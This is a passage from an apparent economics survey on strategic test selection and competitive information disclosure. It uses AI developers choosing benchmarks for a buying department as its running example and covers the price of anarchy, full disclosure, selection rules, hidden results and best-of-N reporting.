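The *price of anarchy* measures what is lost when people choose for themselves instead of following a central plan. In road traffic, it compares the average journey time when drivers pick their own routes with the average when a planner assigns the routes. Here it is the error when firms choose their own tests divided by the error under the best assignment. This ratio is about 1.107 compared with the best independent random assignment and about 1.383 compared with the best pair of assigned tests.

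In 1,000 purchases, the department would pick the worse model about 231 times under free choice. The best independent random assignment would reduce this to 208, and the best pair of tests to 167.

The comparison extends to more than two firms if the principal wants a full ranking with as few misranked pairs as possible and each firm wants the highest average rank. Every pair of firms then plays the same game as in the two-firm case, so the share of misranked pairs under free choice stays at about 23 per cent. The price of anarchy also stays the same relative to the best independent random assignment, but it falls relative to the best assigned tests, to about 1.26 with three firms and 1.14 with ten. It falls because coordinating the tests helps the principal less when there are more firms.

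These figures count only the principal's losses, whereas the price of anarchy usually includes everyone's welfare. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025) also leave out the competitors' welfare in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, a later paper on a broader class of games. They do so because competitors may measure their gains on a different scale from the principal's, and because those gains may be payments from the principal, which cancel out in total welfare. This choice matters little in the two-firm game, because the principal always selects exactly one firm. The firms' chances of winning therefore add up to 1 whatever tests they take, and only the principal's error can change.

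The later paper also uses a different benchmark, the result the principal would get with full information. That benchmark would not work for error probabilities, because a fully informed principal makes no errors, so the ratio would be infinite.

### Where the loss comes from

Letting each firm choose its own test leads to about 64 more mistakes per 1,000 purchases than using the best pair of tests. About 42 of these occur because the firms choose separately and sometimes pick tests that are close together. A principal who draws the tests independently has the same problem. The other 22 occur because the firms draw from a worse distribution than the principal would.

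| How the tests are set | A given test separates the products | Both tests do | Neither does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median test for both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25.0% |
| Free choice | 38% | 21% | 46% | 23.1% |
| Best independent random assignment | 46% | 33% | 42% | 20.8% |
| Best pair of assigned tests | 44% | 22% | 33% | 16.7% |

Individually, freely chosen tests are the least informative in the table because so many are very easy or very hard. One extreme test adds little error if the other test is well placed. If one firm drew its test from the equilibrium distribution and the principal drew the other evenly from 1/4 to 3/4, the error would be 21.5 per cent, only slightly above the best possible 20.8. When both firms draw from the equilibrium distribution, the increase over 20.8 is about three and a half times as large, because both tests can be extreme. If one test is at 0.85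 and the other at 0.95, for example, both products usually fail and the error is 37 per cent.

The firms have no reason to prevent this, because the game between them is *zero-sum*, meaning that any increase in one firm's chance of winning is an equal decrease in the other's. More accurate selection helps the firm with the better product and hurts the other. Since the firms choose their tests before they know whose product is better, they are indifferent to accuracy. The next table gives a product's chance of selection under the same four arrangements. In the best pair, a coin toss decides which firm gets which test.

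| Quality of the product | Median test for both | Free choice | Best independent random assignment | Best pair of assigned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the best possible) | 75% | 82% | 79% | 83% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 72% | 79% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| 0 (the worst possible) | 25% | 18% | 21% | 17% |
| Average over all products | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

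A developer that knew it had an outstanding model would care which arrangement the department used, but a developer that knows only what the department knows expects to win half the time under any of them. It can improve those odds only by choosing a better test than its rival expects, whether or not that choice helps the department.

A product of the highest quality does better under free choice than under the best independent random assignment, because some of the tests are hard enough to distinguish it from products that are only good. But few products are that good, and the principal loses more from the pairs that extreme tests fail to separate than it gains from identifying the best ones.

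### Free choice compared with a common test

Free choice is still better for the principal than giving both firms the same test, even the median one. It reduces the error from 25 to about 23 per cent. Letting the developers choose therefore hurts a department that could assign them different tests, but helps one that must treat them identically and would otherwise run a single test.

The gain comes from the firms' efforts to be unpredictable. A single median test is more likely than a single freely chosen test to separate two products, but a second median test adds nothing to the first. Two freely chosen tests almost never have the same difficulty, and they differ by 0.29 on average, so the second often separates products that the first does not.

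Real developers are unlikely to choose their tests at random on purpose, and *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) focuses on equilibria that don't require them to. The game with threshold tests has no such equilibrium, but a developer's choice only needs to be unpredictable to its rival. A choice that depends on internal deadlines or on which specialists are free may look random from outside.

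Still, choices made this way might not follow the equilibrium frequencies. If both developers habitually picked the same well-known test, the department would again have a common test, and probably not one at the median.

The gain also disappears if one developer sees the other's choice before making its own. The second developer will choose a slightly harder test and win with a probability of about 1 − t(1 − t), where t is the difficulty of the first test. The first developer can minimise this probability by choosing the median test, but it still loses about three times in four. The department then has two almost identical tests near the median and an error of 25 per cent. The department can avoid this by asking for both choices in sealed envelopes and opening them together.

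## More informative tests, more firms and unequal firms

A pass/fail test gives the department little information about a model. Suppose each developer could instead commit to any way of reporting its model's quality, measured on the percentile scale from 0 to 1. It might promise to publish the exact figure, to state only which tenth of the range the model is in, or to reveal nothing, and it must keep that promise once it knows the result. The department then picks the model whose report implies the higher average quality.

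Banerjee and colleagues point out that the only equilibrium is then *full disclosure*, in which the principal learns each product's quality exactly. The principal never picks the worse product, so it does better than with even the best pair of assigned pass/fail tests. The 23 per cent error under free choice therefore arises from competition combined with coarse tests, not from competition alone.

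### Why firms disclose everything

The result comes from *Competitive Advertising and Pricing* (Hwang, Kim and Boleslavsky, 2019), which studies firms that compete on price and on how much they tell consumers about their products. When prices are equal, the firms compete only on information and play the same game as the two developers.

Suppose the rival reveals its exact quality, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A product's chance of beating the rival then equals its apparent quality, so a product that appears to have a quality of 0.7 wins 70 per cent of the time. A firm can spread its apparent quality in many ways, but the average is always ½. It therefore wins half the time whatever it reports, and gains nothing by hiding information.

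A firm can take advantage of a rival that hides some information about quality. Suppose the rival gives the same report for all products between 0.4 and 0.6, so that they all appear to be 0.5, and reveals every other quality exactly. The firm can use the same grouping but leave out the worst products in the group. The rest appear slightly better than 0.5 and beat the rival's whole group, so the firm wins almost 52 per cent of the time. This is the same strategy as taking a slightly harder test. It doesn't work against a firm that discloses everything, because there is no group to beat.

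Hwang and colleagues prove that two firms disclose everything only if better products are at least as common as worse ones throughout the range of quality. This condition holds when quality is measured in percentiles, because all levels are then equally common. But a department that cares how much better one model is than another needs the original units, and in those units excellent products may be rarer than ordinary ones, which would violate the condition.

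In one of their examples, quality follows an exponential distribution, so better products are always rarer. The firms blur their reports so that apparent quality is uniformly distributed between zero and twice the average. If the average is 1, the selected product has expected quality of 1.33, compared with 1.5 under full disclosure and 1 if the principal picks at random.

Hwang and colleagues find that requiring firms to provide more information can harm consumers, because hiding some of the differences between products can lower prices.

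### Hiding bad products among good ones

Full disclosure also depends on the principal comparing averages. With threshold tests, the product with the higher average is also more likely to be better, but this may not hold with other reports. For example, a report might show that a product's quality is either 0.9 or 0.4, with 0.9 slightly more likely, when the rival's quality is known to be 0.8. The first product has a lower average, about 0.65, but is more likely to be the better one.

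A firm could exploit a principal that always picks the product more likely to be better. It could group each quality in the upper half of the range with the quality 0.5 below it, and reveal a few of the low-quality cases separately so that the higher quality in each group is slightly more likely. This firm would win almost 75 per cent of the time against a rival that discloses everything, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium with such a principal. The principal can restore it by committing in advance to compare average percentiles. The principal loses nothing in equilibrium by doing this, because the reports are then exact and the product with the higher average is the better one.

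Firms can use a similar trick with pass/fail results. Banerjee and colleagues consider firms that may freely decide which qualities pass and which fail. Such a firm needs only *band tests*, which give one result to products between two quality levels and the other result to all other products. Banerjee and colleagues show that firms would not keep using ordinary threshold tests, because some band tests win more than half the time against a rival that follows the threshold equilibrium.

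One example is a test that fails products between 0.1 and 0.4 and passes all the others. It wins about 52 per cent of the time. The worst tenth of products pass, but they make up only a seventh of all passes, so a product that passes is still likely to be good. Banerjee and colleagues did not find the new equilibrium and expect it to be hard to describe.

### Tests with several grades

A test with two cut-offs sorts products into three grades. If the department assigned such tests, it could use cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.6 for one product and 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The four cut-offs divide the range into five equal intervals. The error is half the chance that both products lie in the same interval, or 10 per cent.

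The equilibrium when firms choose their own cut-offs is an open problem. Banerjee and colleagues report that even the case of two cut-offs is hard to solve, because a high grade on one test does not always beat a lower grade on another, whereas a pass always beats a fail when tests are pass/fail. For example, an A on a test with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2 implies an average quality of 0.6, while a B on a test with cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.95 implies 0.825.

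AI benchmarks usually produce scores with many levels, so they resemble graded tests more than pass/fail ones. The extra levels do not bring developers close to full disclosure if developers can choose the benchmark, because they can pick an easy one on which most levels only distinguish weak models from each other.

### Two proposals competing for one slot

*Limited Capacity in Project Selection* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) studies an organisation that must decide which of two proposals to fund. Each proposal is either good or bad, and everyone agrees on the chance that it is good. Each proposer can commit to any way of producing evidence about its own proposal, but cannot withhold the outcome. The organisation funds a proposal only if, given the evidence, the chance that it is good reaches a certain threshold.

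Suppose the organisation funds a proposal only if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good, and each of two proposals starts with a 30 per cent chance. If the organisation can fund both, the proposers do not compete. Each produces evidence that raises the chance to exactly 50 per cent as often as possible, which is 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise shows that the proposal is bad. Half of the funded proposals are bad, so the organisation gains nothing on average from the evidence.

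If the organisation can fund only one proposal, a proposer whose evidence just reaches the bar often loses to its rival. In equilibrium, about 57 per cent of the time, each proposer's evidence shows that its proposal is bad. Otherwise, the chance that the proposal is good, given the evidence, is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 88 per cent. The organisation funds a good proposal 48 per cent of the time, a bad one 20 per cent of the time and neither 32 per cent of the time. With full disclosure, it would fund a good one 51 per cent of the time and never a bad one.

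Competition therefore improves the evidence in this case but does not make it complete. With the same bar and proposals that are equally likely to be good, full disclosure is an equilibrium only if that likelihood is at least two-thirds.

Boleslavsky and Cotton conclude that the organisation is often better off with less money. If it could fund both proposals and already expected both to be good, the proposers would have no reason to produce evidence. Being able to fund only one gives them a reason, although the organisation may then have to turn down a good proposal. In this example, the organisation does better funding only one unless each proposal has more than about a 73 per cent chance of being good.

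### When competition is sure to add information

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study competition in a setting where each competitor can produce much more evidence. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the key condition is that any competitor can, by changing only its own evidence, bring about any outcome in which the principal knows more. In practice, each must be able to produce evidence about everything that matters to the decision, including the other competitors' products.

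Boleslavsky and Cotton give the example of a trial, in which the prosecution and the defence both produce evidence about the same defendant. If either side would gain from the court knowing more, it can supply the evidence itself, so an outcome is stable only if neither side wants to reveal more. Competition then leads to at least as much information as collusion. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) also find that more competition tends to increase information when each competitor can choose any kind of evidence, including evidence correlated with the others'.

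Developers that test only their own models do not meet this condition, because even if one discloses everything about its model, the department still knows nothing about the other's. Threshold tests are also a problem, because a firm that raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 replaces one piece of information with another instead of adding to it. Developers would come closer to the condition if each could publish detailed tests of both models.

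### More than two competitors

Boleslavsky and Cotton's model has two proposers. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, allow any number of proposers, all with the same prospects, and any finite number of quality levels. They prove that there is a unique symmetric equilibrium, that each proposer discloses more as the number of proposers grows, and that disclosure approaches full disclosure as that number goes to infinity.

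With a finite number of quality levels, firms never disclose everything. If they all did, they would tie whenever every product was of the worst quality, and a firm that left a slight doubt about its bad products would win all of those ties. If quality varies continuously, exact ties almost never happen, and Hwang and colleagues show that disclosure can become full with a finite number of firms.

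The next table compares the two cases. In the first, products are good or bad with equal probability and the principal has no bar. The second is an example from a later draft, Hwang, Kim and Boleslavsky (2022), in which quality follows an exponential curve cut off at 3.

| Number of firms | Two quality levels: share of good products that firms show for certain to be good | Exponential curve: share of products whose exact quality firms reveal |
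|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 76% | 32% |
| 7 | 99% | 82% |
| 14 | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 22 | Over 99.9% | 100% |

When a firm has many rivals, at least one of them probably has a very good product, so a firm whose report makes its product look decent will almost always lose. The firm does better with a small chance of looking excellent, which it can get only by also revealing when its product is poor.

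These results assume that the principal selects one product and cannot reject them all. Hwang and colleagues show that relaxing either assumption rules out full disclosure. Suppose the department appoints two of three developers, whose models' qualities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A developer then needs to beat only the weaker of its two rivals, so it gains little from showing that its model is outstanding. In equilibrium, the developers blur their reports so much that no model appears to have a quality above 0.75.

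Now suppose that there are two developers and the department buys nothing unless a model appears to be at least 0.5. If one developer discloses everything, the other would win 37.5 per cent of the time by doing the same. If the other instead revealed nothing, its model would always appear to be exactly 0.5, and it would win 50 per cent of the time. In both cases, developers still approach full disclosure as their number grows, provided the number of winners stays fixed.

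These results do not settle what happens when several firms choose pass/fail tests and the principal wants only the best product. Banerjee and colleagues leave that problem open even for three firms.

### Unequal firms

When one competitor looks stronger from the start, the weaker one has more reason to disclose. Boleslavsky and Cotton prove that a proposer's evidence stays as informative or becomes more so as its rival's prospects improve. Suppose the bar for acceptance is a 50 per cent chance of being good, and one proposal has a 90 per cent chance while the other has a 50 per cent chance. The stronger proposer shows that its proposal is certainly good 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the organisation believing that it has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being good, so it never reveals that its proposal is bad. The weaker proposer discloses everything and wins 30 per cent of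 the time, compared with 10 per cent if it revealed nothing.

A stronger firm may also have reason not to fully reveal its best results. If its best possible product is better than anything its rival could have, its top products would win anyway, so the firm can group them with slightly worse ones to help those win too. Hwang and colleagues prove that, for any number of firms, full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the firms' best possible qualities differ.

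Banerjee and colleagues ask whether, under threshold tests, a weaker developer would adopt a "moon shot" strategy, taking very hard tests in the hope of an occasional pass. To see why it might, suppose the weaker developer's quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the stronger one's between 0.2 and 1.2. The stronger developer takes a test with a pass level of 0.7, which half of its products pass.

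If the weaker developer takes a test that every product passes, it wins whenever the stronger one fails, which is half the time. A somewhat harder test makes it worse off, because its product passes less often and a pass still doesn't beat the stronger rival's pass. But if the test's pass level is just above 0.9, a pass beats any result the rival can get, and a fail still beats the rival's fail. The weaker developer then wins 55 per cent of the time, although its product fails about nine times in ten. Against an equal rival that took the median test, it would need a test only slightly harder than the median for a pass to beat any result the rival can get.

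This gamble is only the best reply to one fixed test, and the stronger developer would change its test in response. It is still a conjecture that the weaker firm gambles this way in equilibrium. The equilibrium is hard to find because a pass at a given level means something different for each firm, so the principal can no longer rank two passes by difficulty alone.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders*, find that unequal competitors may have no equilibrium even when reports are unrestricted, whereas equal competitors always have a symmetric one.

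The firms' qualities may also be correlated, for example if two AI developers use similar methods. Au and Kawai identify two opposing effects in *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information*. The first can discourage disclosure, because good news about one product makes strong evidence for its rival more likely. The second, which they call the underdog-handicap effect, encourages disclosure and dominates when the firms' prospects differ and their qualities are highly correlated. As the correlation approaches its maximum, both firms disclose everything.

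### Selection rules that induce truthful reports

The principal can also influence what firms disclose by committing to a selection rule before the firms decide how to report. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies a principal that may choose one of two products or neither. Each product is good or bad, and the principal gains as much from choosing a good one as it loses from choosing a bad one. Each firm reports only on its own product and commits to a way of reporting before it learns the product's quality.

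Suppose each product independently has an even chance of being good. The principal picks the product more likely to be good, tossing a coin if they are tied, but accepts it only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If both firms report truthfully, each wins 37.5 per cent of the time. If one firm always reports "good" while its rival stays truthful, that firm wins whenever the rival's product is bad, which is 50 per cent of the time.

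Teja and colleagues work out when truthful reporting is an equilibrium under this ordinary rule. With a fair coin, the chance that both products are good must be at least twice the chance that only the first is good, and at least twice the chance that only the second is. If the products are independent and equally likely to be good, each must have at least a two-thirds chance of being good, as in the example with one slot.

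If the principal commits to a randomised rule, truthful reporting is an equilibrium regardless of the firms' prospects. Under one such rule, the principal selects each firm with a probability equal to the chance that only its product is good plus half the chance that both are, and otherwise selects neither. For example, if the reports imply that one product has a 60 per cent chance of being good and the other is certainly bad, the principal selects the first firm with a probability of 60 per cent.

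Under this rule, a vague report gives a firm only the average of the chances of winning that exact reports would have given it. The firm that always reports "good" in the example above wins 37.5 per cent of the time, the same as if it told the truth. When both firms are truthful, the principal never chooses a bad product and always chooses a good one if there is one. In the earlier example with one slot, it would fund a good proposal 51 per cent of the time instead of 48. A principal that must select one of the products can use a similar rule, choosing each with equal probability when both are bad.

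Firms do equally well with vague reports under this rule, so they have no positive reason to be truthful. Teja and colleagues guarantee that a truthful equilibrium exists, but other equilibria may be worse for the principal. Their conditions also allow stricter rules that give vague reports a lower chance of selection, such as refusing any product whose quality remains in doubt. The principal must then keep its word and refuse even a product that is 90 per cent likely to be good, which may be hard for a department that needs a model.

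The proof covers only products with two quality levels and firms with no private information about their rivals. Teja and colleagues also leave open how well the rules work when the principal misestimates the chances, and they have not tried the rules on real decision-makers.

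## When firms know how well they would do or can hide results

In the models so far, a firm chooses its test without knowing how good its product is, and the principal always sees the result. But an AI developer can usually run a test in private first, so it may know how its model will do before submitting it, and it can withhold a bad result.

Developers' knowledge of their own models can help the principal when they can't hide results. Suppose both developers know their models' exact quality, the tests have no noise, and the department sees every result. A model with a quality of 0.72 passes any test up to 0.72, and its developer should take the test at exactly that level. A pass there beats every fail and every pass on an easier test. The model would fail a harder test, and that fail would beat only a rival that failed an easier test, which a pass at 0.72 would also beat.

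If both developers choose this way, both models pass and the department picks the one with the harder test. The error falls from about 23 per cent to zero, under the same selection rule as before. The department learns only from the choice of test, much as it would from the honest self-reports that Heese studied. The conditions are just as demanding, because with noisy tests a weak developer can copy a strong one's choice and hope to pass by luck.

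### When weak firms copy strong ones

Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, study a seller that knows whether its product is good or bad but cannot prove it. The seller picks a public reviewer, who passes or fails the product, and sets the product's price after the verdict. The reviewers differ only in toughness and are equally expert, meaning that the gap between a good product's chance of passing and a bad one's is the same for all of them.

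Suppose the gap is 60 percentage points. The softest reviewer passes every good product and 40 per cent of bad ones, a reviewer in the middle passes 80 per cent of good products and 20 per cent of bad ones, and the toughest passes 60 per cent of good products and no bad ones. If a good product is worth 100 to buyers and a bad one nothing, the seller of a good product can expect the following average prices.

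| Buyers' initial belief that the product is good | Softest reviewer | Middle reviewer | Toughest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.7 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| 70% | 85.4 | 79.6 | 79.3 |

When buyers doubt the product, the seller does best with the toughest reviewer, because a pass proves that the product is good and raises the price to 100. When buyers already think well of the product, a pass raises the price less, and the seller does better with a reviewer who is certain to pass a good product. Gill and Sgroi prove that the best choice is always one of these two extremes, whatever the level of expertise.

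Buyers may also have their own information. If it is precise, most of them already lean towards a good product, so its seller picks the softest reviewer. If it is imprecise, the choice depends on buyers' initial belief, as in the table. Gill and Sgroi suggest this could explain two of Microsoft's decisions. Windows 7 resembled earlier versions that buyers knew well, and Microsoft gave an early preview to a blogger known to favour the company. Buyers knew less about the PC version of the game Halo, for which Microsoft invited a review site that had called the original one of the most overrated games of all time.

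In this model, buyers learn nothing about quality from a seller's choice of reviewer. A seller with a bad product makes the same choice as one with a good product, because any other choice would reveal that its product is bad and leave it with nothing. So a department shouldn't treat the choice of a tough test as evidence of quality in itself. An unknown developer with a poor model would also choose the tough test if unknown developers with good models did.

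The result depends on flexible prices. In earlier work with fixed prices, the same two economists found that a very slightly tough test was best. A developer competing for a contract may not be able to adjust its price, but its chance of winning can play the same role. If the rival's apparent quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a developer's chance of winning equals its own apparent quality, so the figures in the table can be read as percentage chances of selection.

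### Learning from a choice of tests

The principal can sometimes design the menu of tests so that a firm's choice reveals something about the firm. Hancart (2022), in *Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests*, considers a principal that must accept or reject an agent who knows its own type and always wants to be accepted. The principal offers a menu of tests, the agent picks one, and the principal decides after seeing both the choice and the result.

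One of the examples is a university that lets applicants opt out of a standardised test. Some good students do badly on the test, and weak students who have prepared for it often outscore them. The next table uses shares of applicants that fit the example's conditions.

| Type of student | Share of applicants | Chance of a high grade | Chance of admission if the test is compulsory | Chance of admission if students can opt out |
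|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and tests well | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Good, but tests badly | 15% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Weak | 30% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

When the test is compulsory, the university admits everyone with a high grade. When it is optional, all the good students who test badly opt out, and so do half of the weak students. Those who opt out are then equally likely to be good or weak, and the university admits two-thirds of them. It cannot admit them all, because every weak student would then opt out. At two-thirds, weak students have the same chance of admission whether or not they take the test. The university admits more good students than it would with a compulsory test, without admitting more weak ones.

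A department could gain in the same way by letting developers choose between a coding test and a writing test, if it would be happy with a model that is good at either. Hancart finds that it should then offer both tests, since a developer with a good model can pick the one that suits the model. If the department needs a model that is good at both tasks, a single test is sometimes better.

If the tests differ only in difficulty, one test is enough for a principal that accepts or rejects a single agent. That principal only needs to know whether the agent is good enough, and one well-chosen test is the best way to find out. In the earlier case, where informed developers reveal everything through the difficulty they choose, the principal is comparing two developers and needs to know which is better even if both are good enough.

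### When principals compete for applicants

A developer may also choose among buyers and apply only to the one whose test suits it. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2026) studies two identical organisations that want to attract good applicants from the same pool. Each announces a test and a rule for accepting applicants. Applicants know how good they are and can apply to only one organisation.

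If both organisations have unlimited places, they choose tests that are as accurate as possible, and as easy as possible while still affecting their decisions. Suppose strong applicants have a 90 per cent chance of passing an easy test and a 60 per cent chance of passing a hard one, while weak applicants' chances are 60 and 20 per cent. One organisation uses the easy test and accepts everyone who passes. If the other used the hard test in the same way, nobody would apply to it, so it must also accept some applicants who fail. It starts to attract weak applicants when it accepts half of those who fail, but strong ones only when it accepts three-quarters, so the harder test brings in a worse pool.

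The result reverses when places are limited. Suppose so many applicants pass the easy test that only half of them get a place, while everyone who passes the hard test gets one. A strong applicant then has a 45 per cent chance of a place with the easy test and 60 per cent with the hard one, while a weak applicant has a 30 per cent chance with the easy test and 20 per cent with the hard one. Strong applicants therefore prefer the hard test, and Hancart shows that both organisations then use the hardest test available. The same happens if they have unlimited places but compete by offering higher wages.

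A department that buys a single model is closer to the case with limited places. If it competes with other buyers for developers, a hard test may discourage weak developers from applying. A body that certifies every model that meets its standard has no limit on places, and competition with other certifiers could push it towards easier tests.

### Passing off a bad result as no result

In all these models, the principal sees the result of the firm's test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), the seller can hide it. At first the seller knows no more about its product than buyers do. It picks a test in private, learns the result, and either publishes both the test and its result or says nothing. Tests sometimes produce no result that the seller could show, so buyers who hear nothing cannot tell whether the product failed.

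Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and a quarter of tests produce no usable result, regardless of quality. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If they believe that sellers take the median test and hide every fail, they value a product with no published result at 0.35 on average, because the seller may be hiding a fail. They would value a product they knew nothing about at 0.5.

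A seller could exploit that belief by secretly taking an easier test with a pass mark of 0.35. Products between 0.35 and 0.5 would then pass, and a pass at that level is worth 0.675. Products that fail would still sell for 0.35, because buyers would not know the seller had changed tests. The seller's average price would rise from 0.5 to about 0.508. Sellers stop gaining from such switches only when buyers expect the test that gives the lowest price to a seller who reports no result. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle.

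In the example, that test has a difficulty of 1/3, and a product with no published result is then also worth 1/3. More generally, if tests produce no usable result with probability q, the seller's choice is

θ = √q/(1 + √q).

The test gets easier as testing becomes more reliable. Its difficulty is 1/6 if 4 per cent of tests produce no result, and 1/11 if 1 per cent do. Buyers are then so suspicious when no result is published that almost any pass is worth publishing, but they learn little from a pass because 90 per cent of products would get one.

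A regulator that wants prices to match quality as closely as possible would set a higher pass mark. With a pass mark of 1/3, a product that barely passes sells for 2/3, the average quality of all passing products, even though the price of an untested product would be almost exactly right for it. Prices match quality best when the pass mark is halfway between the price of a passing product and the price of an untested one, which in the example is at about 0.58. If the regulator bans easier tests, sellers will choose the easiest one it allows. When tests are costly, DeMarzo and colleagues show that a suitable minimum standard also saves money, because fewer sellers find it worthwhile to be tested.

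Sellers in this model have no reason to pay for detailed results. Once a product has done well enough that disclosing its result is better than withholding it, finer grades would raise some prices and lower others without changing the average. If detailed tests cost more or fail more often, sellers choose simple pass/fail certificates instead.

Competition could bring the pass mark back up. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that sellers choose harder tests when their reward rises more than in proportion to apparent quality, as it can in a contest with several rivals. For example, against three rivals whose apparent qualities are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a product with an apparent quality of 0.9 wins 73 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for one at 0.45.

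Sellers with some inside knowledge may also choose different tests depending on what they know. DeMarzo and colleagues describe equilibria in which a seller with bad news takes an easy test, and a seller with good news takes one hard enough to deter the seller with bad news from copying. The choice of test is then a signal, unlike in Gill and Sgroi's model, where a bad product is worthless once buyers recognise it, so its seller always copies the good seller's choice. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a seller with bad news still has something to sell, and may prefer an easy pass at a modest price to a probable fail on the harder test.

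### Showing the better of two attributes

DeMarzo and colleagues leave open what happens when a seller takes several tests and publishes only some of the results. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, solve a simple case in which a product's value is the sum of two independent attributes and the firm can reveal only one. They mainly study advertisers that use personal data to decide which feature to show each customer, but they note that the same analysis covers a firm that picks the better of two quality tests.

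Suppose a model's quality is the sum of its coding ability and its writing ability, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the department sees only one of the two. If the developer picks which one at random, the department learns nothing about the other and expects it to be 0.5. If the developer always shows the higher one, the department knows the other is lower and expects it to be half the one shown.

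| Attribute shown | Expected total if picked at random | Expected total if it is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.35 |

The department learns more when the developer shows its better attribute than when it shows a random one. Each attribute has a variance of 1/12, so total quality has a variance of 1/6. If the developer shows a random attribute u, the department's estimate of total quality is u + ½, which has a variance of 1/12, or 50 per cent of the total variance. If the developer shows the better attribute m, the estimate is 3m/2. The better of two uniform attributes has a variance of 1/18, so this estimate has a variance of 9/4 × 1/18 = 1/8, or 75 per cent of the total variance.

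The improvement carries over to the choice between two developers. When the attributes shown are chosen at random, the department picks the model with the higher figure. The hidden attributes favour the other model half the time, and in half of those cases they outweigh the visible difference, so the department picks the worse model 25 per cent of the time. If both developers show their better attribute, the error rate averaged over all possible pairs is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Letting the firms choose can therefore lead to fewer errors than random assignment, even though each firm chooses to make itself look good.

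Developers will show their better attribute whether or not it helps them. If the department expects random attributes and one developer secretly shows its better one, that developer wins two-thirds of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that, unless firms can commit to do otherwise, all of them show the better attribute in the only equilibrium. When both developers do this, a naive department that always adds 0.5 for the hidden attribute would overrate both models, but would still rank them in the same order as a department that allowed for the selection. Its naivety does harm if only one developer is selective. A department that knew which one could correct for it, and the selective developer would then win only 52 per cent of the time.

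The advantage holds for many common distributions, including the normal and the exponential, but disappears when the main risk is a rare and serious defect. Suppose each attribute is sound 90 per cent of the time and defective otherwise. An attribute picked at random explains half of the variation in quality, while the better of the two explains only about 18 per cent, because the developer has a sound attribute to show in 99 cases out of 100. A department worried about rare, serious defects should therefore choose for itself what to inspect.

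### The best of an unknown number of results

In the two-attribute example, the department knows how many results the developer chose from. It often won't know this when a developer can repeat a test, or privately try several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publish the best.

Suppose a developer runs N equally good tests of the same ability and reports the highest score. Each score is the model's true score plus independent noise that follows a bell curve. If F(x) is the probability that the noise in one score is at most x, the probability that the noise in all N scores is at most x is F(x)ᴺ, which determines the expected value of the highest. In the next table, the model's true score is 70 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The last column compares this model with a better one, whose true score is 72 and whose developer runs one test and reports the result.

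| Number of tests | Expected gain, in standard deviations of noise | Expected reported score | Chance of outscoring the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1 | 37% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 | 68% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0 | 92% |

With five tests, the worse model already wins more than half the time. The first few repetitions matter most, and going from 1 test to 5 has a larger effect than going from 10 to 100.

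If the department knew N, it could subtract the expected gain, and the corrected score would be more reliable than a single one. When noise is normal (follows a bell curve), the best of ten results varies only 59 per cent as much as a single result. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) proves that, with normal noise, an evaluator who knows how many results the other side chose from always gains from this kind of selection. The opposite holds for exponential noise, which occasionally raises a score by a large amount. The best of ten results then varies about 24 per cent more than a single one, because it often includes one of those large increases.

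The advantage can vanish when N is unknown. Suppose the noise is normal and the department knows only that the developer is equally likely to have run one test or ten. Subtracting the average gain corrects too much if the developer ran one test and too little if it ran ten. The remaining error has a standard deviation about 12 per cent larger than that of a single honest result. If the developer is instead equally likely to have run one test or two, the standard deviation is still about 4 per cent smaller than that of a single honest result. Di Tillio and colleagues similarly find that uncertainty about N tends to hurt the evaluator but can leave it better off than with a random result.

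Developers also choose how many tests to run, and weak developers may have more reason to keep trying. *Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2025), a summary of work in progress, considers a sender who pays for each result and reports the highest to a receiver who never sees how many there were. When the sender doesn't know the product's quality at the start, there is always an equilibrium in which the report is partly informative. But a sender who knows from the start that its product is bad may take many more samples to imitate a sender with a good one, which makes the report less informative.

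Senders as a group gain nothing from this effort, because the receiver expects it and on average ends up with the belief it started with. The total cost remains substantial even when each test is very cheap, because a sender that stopped testing early could not prove it and would look worse than its rivals.

These results assume that the principal makes the right correction, which people may not do. In a laboratory experiment based on an earlier model from *Persuasion Bias in Science*, by Di Tillio and colleagues, participants playing researchers manipulated the selection of evidence much as the theory predicts. Those evaluating the evidence departed significantly from the theory, and those playing researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate.

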